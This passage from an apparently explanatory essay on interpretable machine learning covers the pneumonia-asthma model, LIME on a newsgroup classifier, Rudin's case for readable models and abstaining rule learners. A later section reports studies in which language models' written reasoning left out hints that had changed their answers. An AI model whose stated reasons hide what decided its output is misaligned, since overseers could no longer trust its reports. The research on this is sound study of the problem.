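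Recalibration fails when the mix of mail changes. Suppose someone calibrates a filter when 90% of mail is spam, and the share then falls to 32% while the wording within each category stays the same. The prior odds of spam fall by a factor of 19, from 9:1 to about 0.47:1. A message that the filter rates at .95, or odds of 19:1, now has an even chance of being spam.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

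The best-known case of a dangerous error found by reading a model comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, described what happened and applied newer methods to the same problem.

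Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a program that learned if-then rules had produced one that predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma.

The rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals considered pneumonia very dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

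A held-out test couldn't have revealed this, because the test patients had received the same care. The network had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma.

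Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on 9,847 of the patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Doctors can view each of the model's curves on a graph, and each of its ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, as a coloured map. When tested on 4,352 other patients, the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than logistic regression (84.3%) or a random forest (84.6%).

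The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is the same. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed these patterns because the rule-learning program had no rules about them. Correcting the network for asthma alone would therefore have left other patients at risk.

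Seeing these patterns was not enough to recognise them as errors. The model's graph for asthma looks no more suspicious than its graph showing that cancer raises the risk. A reader has to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that hospitals treat patients with asthma differently, and how people will use the model. Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited version suits a health insurer, who wants to predict what happens to patients under the usual care.

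Repairing the model also requires medical knowledge. Suppose a patient's predicted risk would be 10% without the asthma term, and the term lowers his log odds by 0.5, which reduces the risk to 6.3%. Setting the term to zero restores 10%, and changing it to +0.5 gives 15.5%. We can't tell from the data which value is right, because hardly any patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Either edit would probably also make the model score slightly worse on held-out patients, because the original pattern was true for them.

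### Removing header words from a text classifier

Nobody can read a large network in this way, but it is possible to approximate how it treats one input. LIME is a widely used method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many copies of a text with some of the words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each. It then finds a weighted sum of a few words that best reproduces the classifier's outputs, by minimising

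Σ closeness to the original text × (classifier's output − weighted sum)²

The words with the largest weights are the explanation. They describe how the classifier behaves on texts similar to the one being explained, and may not apply to different texts.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that predicted whether newsgroup posts came from a group about Christianity or one about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but it relied partly on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Even without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

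To measure how much the unreliable words hurt generalisation, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version of the classifier after removing many of those words by hand.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Unreliable words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, usually picked the better classifier after seeing explanations of six predictions from each.

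Ribeiro and colleagues then asked such people to improve the original classifier by marking words to remove. The participants knew nothing about the web pages. Each saw ten posts with up to ten highlighted words per post, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that person had marked. After three rounds with different people, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifiers had lost about 200 words on average and were more accurate on the web pages. Participants largely agreed about what to remove, and 174 of the roughly 200 words were chosen by at least half of them.

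This is good evidence that reading explanations can improve performance on a new source. It works because most people know that "Host" has nothing to do with religious belief. But the hand-cleaned version recovered only about a third of the 37 points that the original lost on the web pages, perhaps because people write differently in posts and on web pages, and deleting words can't correct that.

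LIME's explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. In tests on simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text, LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered, but nobody can make the same check on a large network. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs can give different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook this uncertainty. Some classifiers also can't be explained by a list of important words or image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels brown-tinted photographs "retro".

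### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin thinks explanations like LIME's are the wrong remedy when a decision can take away someone's freedom or harm their health. An explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that it's wrong.

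An explanation can predict every output of a model and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, and a defendant would then hear that race was the reason, although the first model never used it. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. COMPAS may well depend on race only through age and criminal record.

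COMPAS was about as accurate as the three-rule list from Florida, but its complexity also creates practical problems. It needs more than 130 answers about each person, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, the score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this.

She also gives a reason to expect that such simple models often exist. A finite dataset usually can't distinguish between many models that are almost equally accurate. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes some that people can read. Dawes's flat maximum is a similar idea, since many different weights gave nearly the same predictions. To find a simple model, a program can minimise

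share of training errors + λ × number of rules

With λ at .01, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

The most serious objection is that readable models may be less accurate. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested their own rule learner on 30 datasets with named features, the kind of data for which Rudin expects little difference in accuracy. The rule learner averaged 77.8% accuracy with about 6 rules and 79.2% with 43. Its most accurate version averaged 83.2%, compared with 86.6% for a random forest, and had 143 rules, more than most people would read.

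Rudin could reply that such tests use fixed data, whereas people who can read a model also find and correct faults in the data. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but correcting the data improved it considerably. However, this is only one project, and not every team has the time or expertise to do this.

In images and ordinary language, the features themselves are hard to interpret. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a bird with examples from training, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks have so far been about as accurate as ordinary ones, but a person who can see which two heads the network matched may not know which similarities it measured. Even when the features have names, the decision can be hard to read. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez had a network detect named attributes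 of birds, then used logistic regression to choose among 20 species. The regression scored 88.5% with all the attributes but only 74.2% when limited to the number the rule learner used, so a reader who looked only at the largest weights would have missed much of what the classifier relied on.

Another objection is that people can game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score also becomes more likely to repay. That answer doesn't work for spam, because a sender who copies the header of a respectable mail program gets a better score and still sends spam, as happened with SpamAssassin in 2003. But a test of which server sent a message is just as easy to read and much harder to fake, so publishing the rules matters less when senders don't control the features.

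Her criticism of explanations is also more convincing for individual decisions than for finding faults. Explanations that are wrong 10% of the time are not good enough for a prisoner asking about a decision, but a developer who repeatedly sees "Posting" in explanations has still found a real problem.

### Rules that signal unfamiliar inputs

A classifier could also warn the reader when its rules don't apply. The rule learner that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez developed gives each rule a match between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. The rule divides its support as follows:

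support for a category = match × that category's share of the rule's training examples

"don't know" = 1 − match

Suppose 80% of a rule's training examples were spam. If a message matches the rule with strength .9, spam gets support of .72, legitimate mail gets .18 and "don't know" gets .10. The program outputs every category whose support is within the "don't know" amount of the highest, so it outputs only spam. If the match is .3, the figures are .24, .06 and .70, and the program outputs both categories, which amounts to abstaining. When several rules match, the program combines their support before choosing which categories to output.

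The strength of a match also falls towards zero when a feature is far outside the range the rule was trained on. In a test on seven datasets, an out-of-range input had a 99% chance of matching less strongly than an ordinary one, compared with 47% without this adjustment.

Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary values are much harder to detect. When the researchers left a category out of training, its members still matched the rules, so they added a measure of how unusual an input was on the features its rules didn't check. This measure ranked a member of the left-out category as more unusual than a familiar input 78% of the time, about as often as the best specialised detector. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, it rejected only 36.5% of the new ones. A new kind of spam made of common words would be closer to this case than to the out-of-range one.

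The warnings are frequent, since the program named a single category in only 74% of cases. The correct category was among those it named 92% of the time, but an answer that lists every category always counts as correct. An email provider couldn't ask people to review a quarter of all mail, though a hospital might accept referring that share of its cases to a doctor.

Answers that name more categories are most useful when inputs change. After the researchers added strong random noise to every feature, accuracy fell to 50%. A version of the method increased the average number of categories it named from 1.35 to 4.10, and included the correct one 77% of the time. A standard method based on the same model's probabilities still named about one category and was right 55% of the time. Readable rules didn't guarantee good probabilities, since the most accurate version's stated confidence differed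 from its actual accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that applies a written policy can explain its verdicts in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights. But the model generates these explanations the same way it generates any other text, and they may leave out what determined the verdict.

To test whether a model's stated reasons are what led to its answer, researchers add something to the input that changes the answer and check whether the reasons mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

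Models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so length is not a sign of honesty. Newer models may do better or worse.

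Written reasoning seems more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated this kind of test with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always wrote out the steps. This suggests that a spam filter's written reasons are more trustworthy when the model has to work through several exceptions in a policy than when it could label an obvious advertisement without reasoning. None of these tests used gpt-oss-safeguard or asked a model to apply a moderation policy, so the inference is tentative.

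Users can check the reason a model gives for a verdict by changing the policy. If the model blocks a shop's email and cites the rule against unrequested promotion, they can delete that rule and run the email again. If the verdict stays the same, the rule probably didn't decide it. DynaGuard-8B usually kept its verdict when Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted the relevant rule.

### When inspection improves a classifier

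Reading a classifier can improve how it generalises when the reader knows something that isn't in the training data. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous, and ordinary web users knew that a header word is irrelevant to religion. For email, a person can often tell which signs a sender could forge. Reading is much less useful when nobody has such knowledge. A reader of Graham's table could not have predicted whether "republic" would help with next year's spam.

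It also helps if the fault is easy to notice. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on pictures where all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A shortcut that people have no name for would be harder to spot.

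Explanations can also reassure people without good reason. Many image explanations highlight the areas that influenced a network. Rudin shows two of these for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog. She could guard against this by also asking for the explanation of a wrong label.

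Readable models can have a similar effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they were no better at following its predictions when they should have, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These people judged single predictions, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project examined a whole model before anyone used it, which is probably the better use of a readable model.

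Even well-informed edits to a classifier need to be tested on data from a new source. Removing unreliable words from the newsgroup classifier lowered its held-out accuracy by 5.4 points, so a developer who relied on that measure would have undone the improvement. Other edits seem just as sensible but fail. When Larson and Leach removed the identification stamps from their training pages, the image networks became slightly less accurate on new documents.
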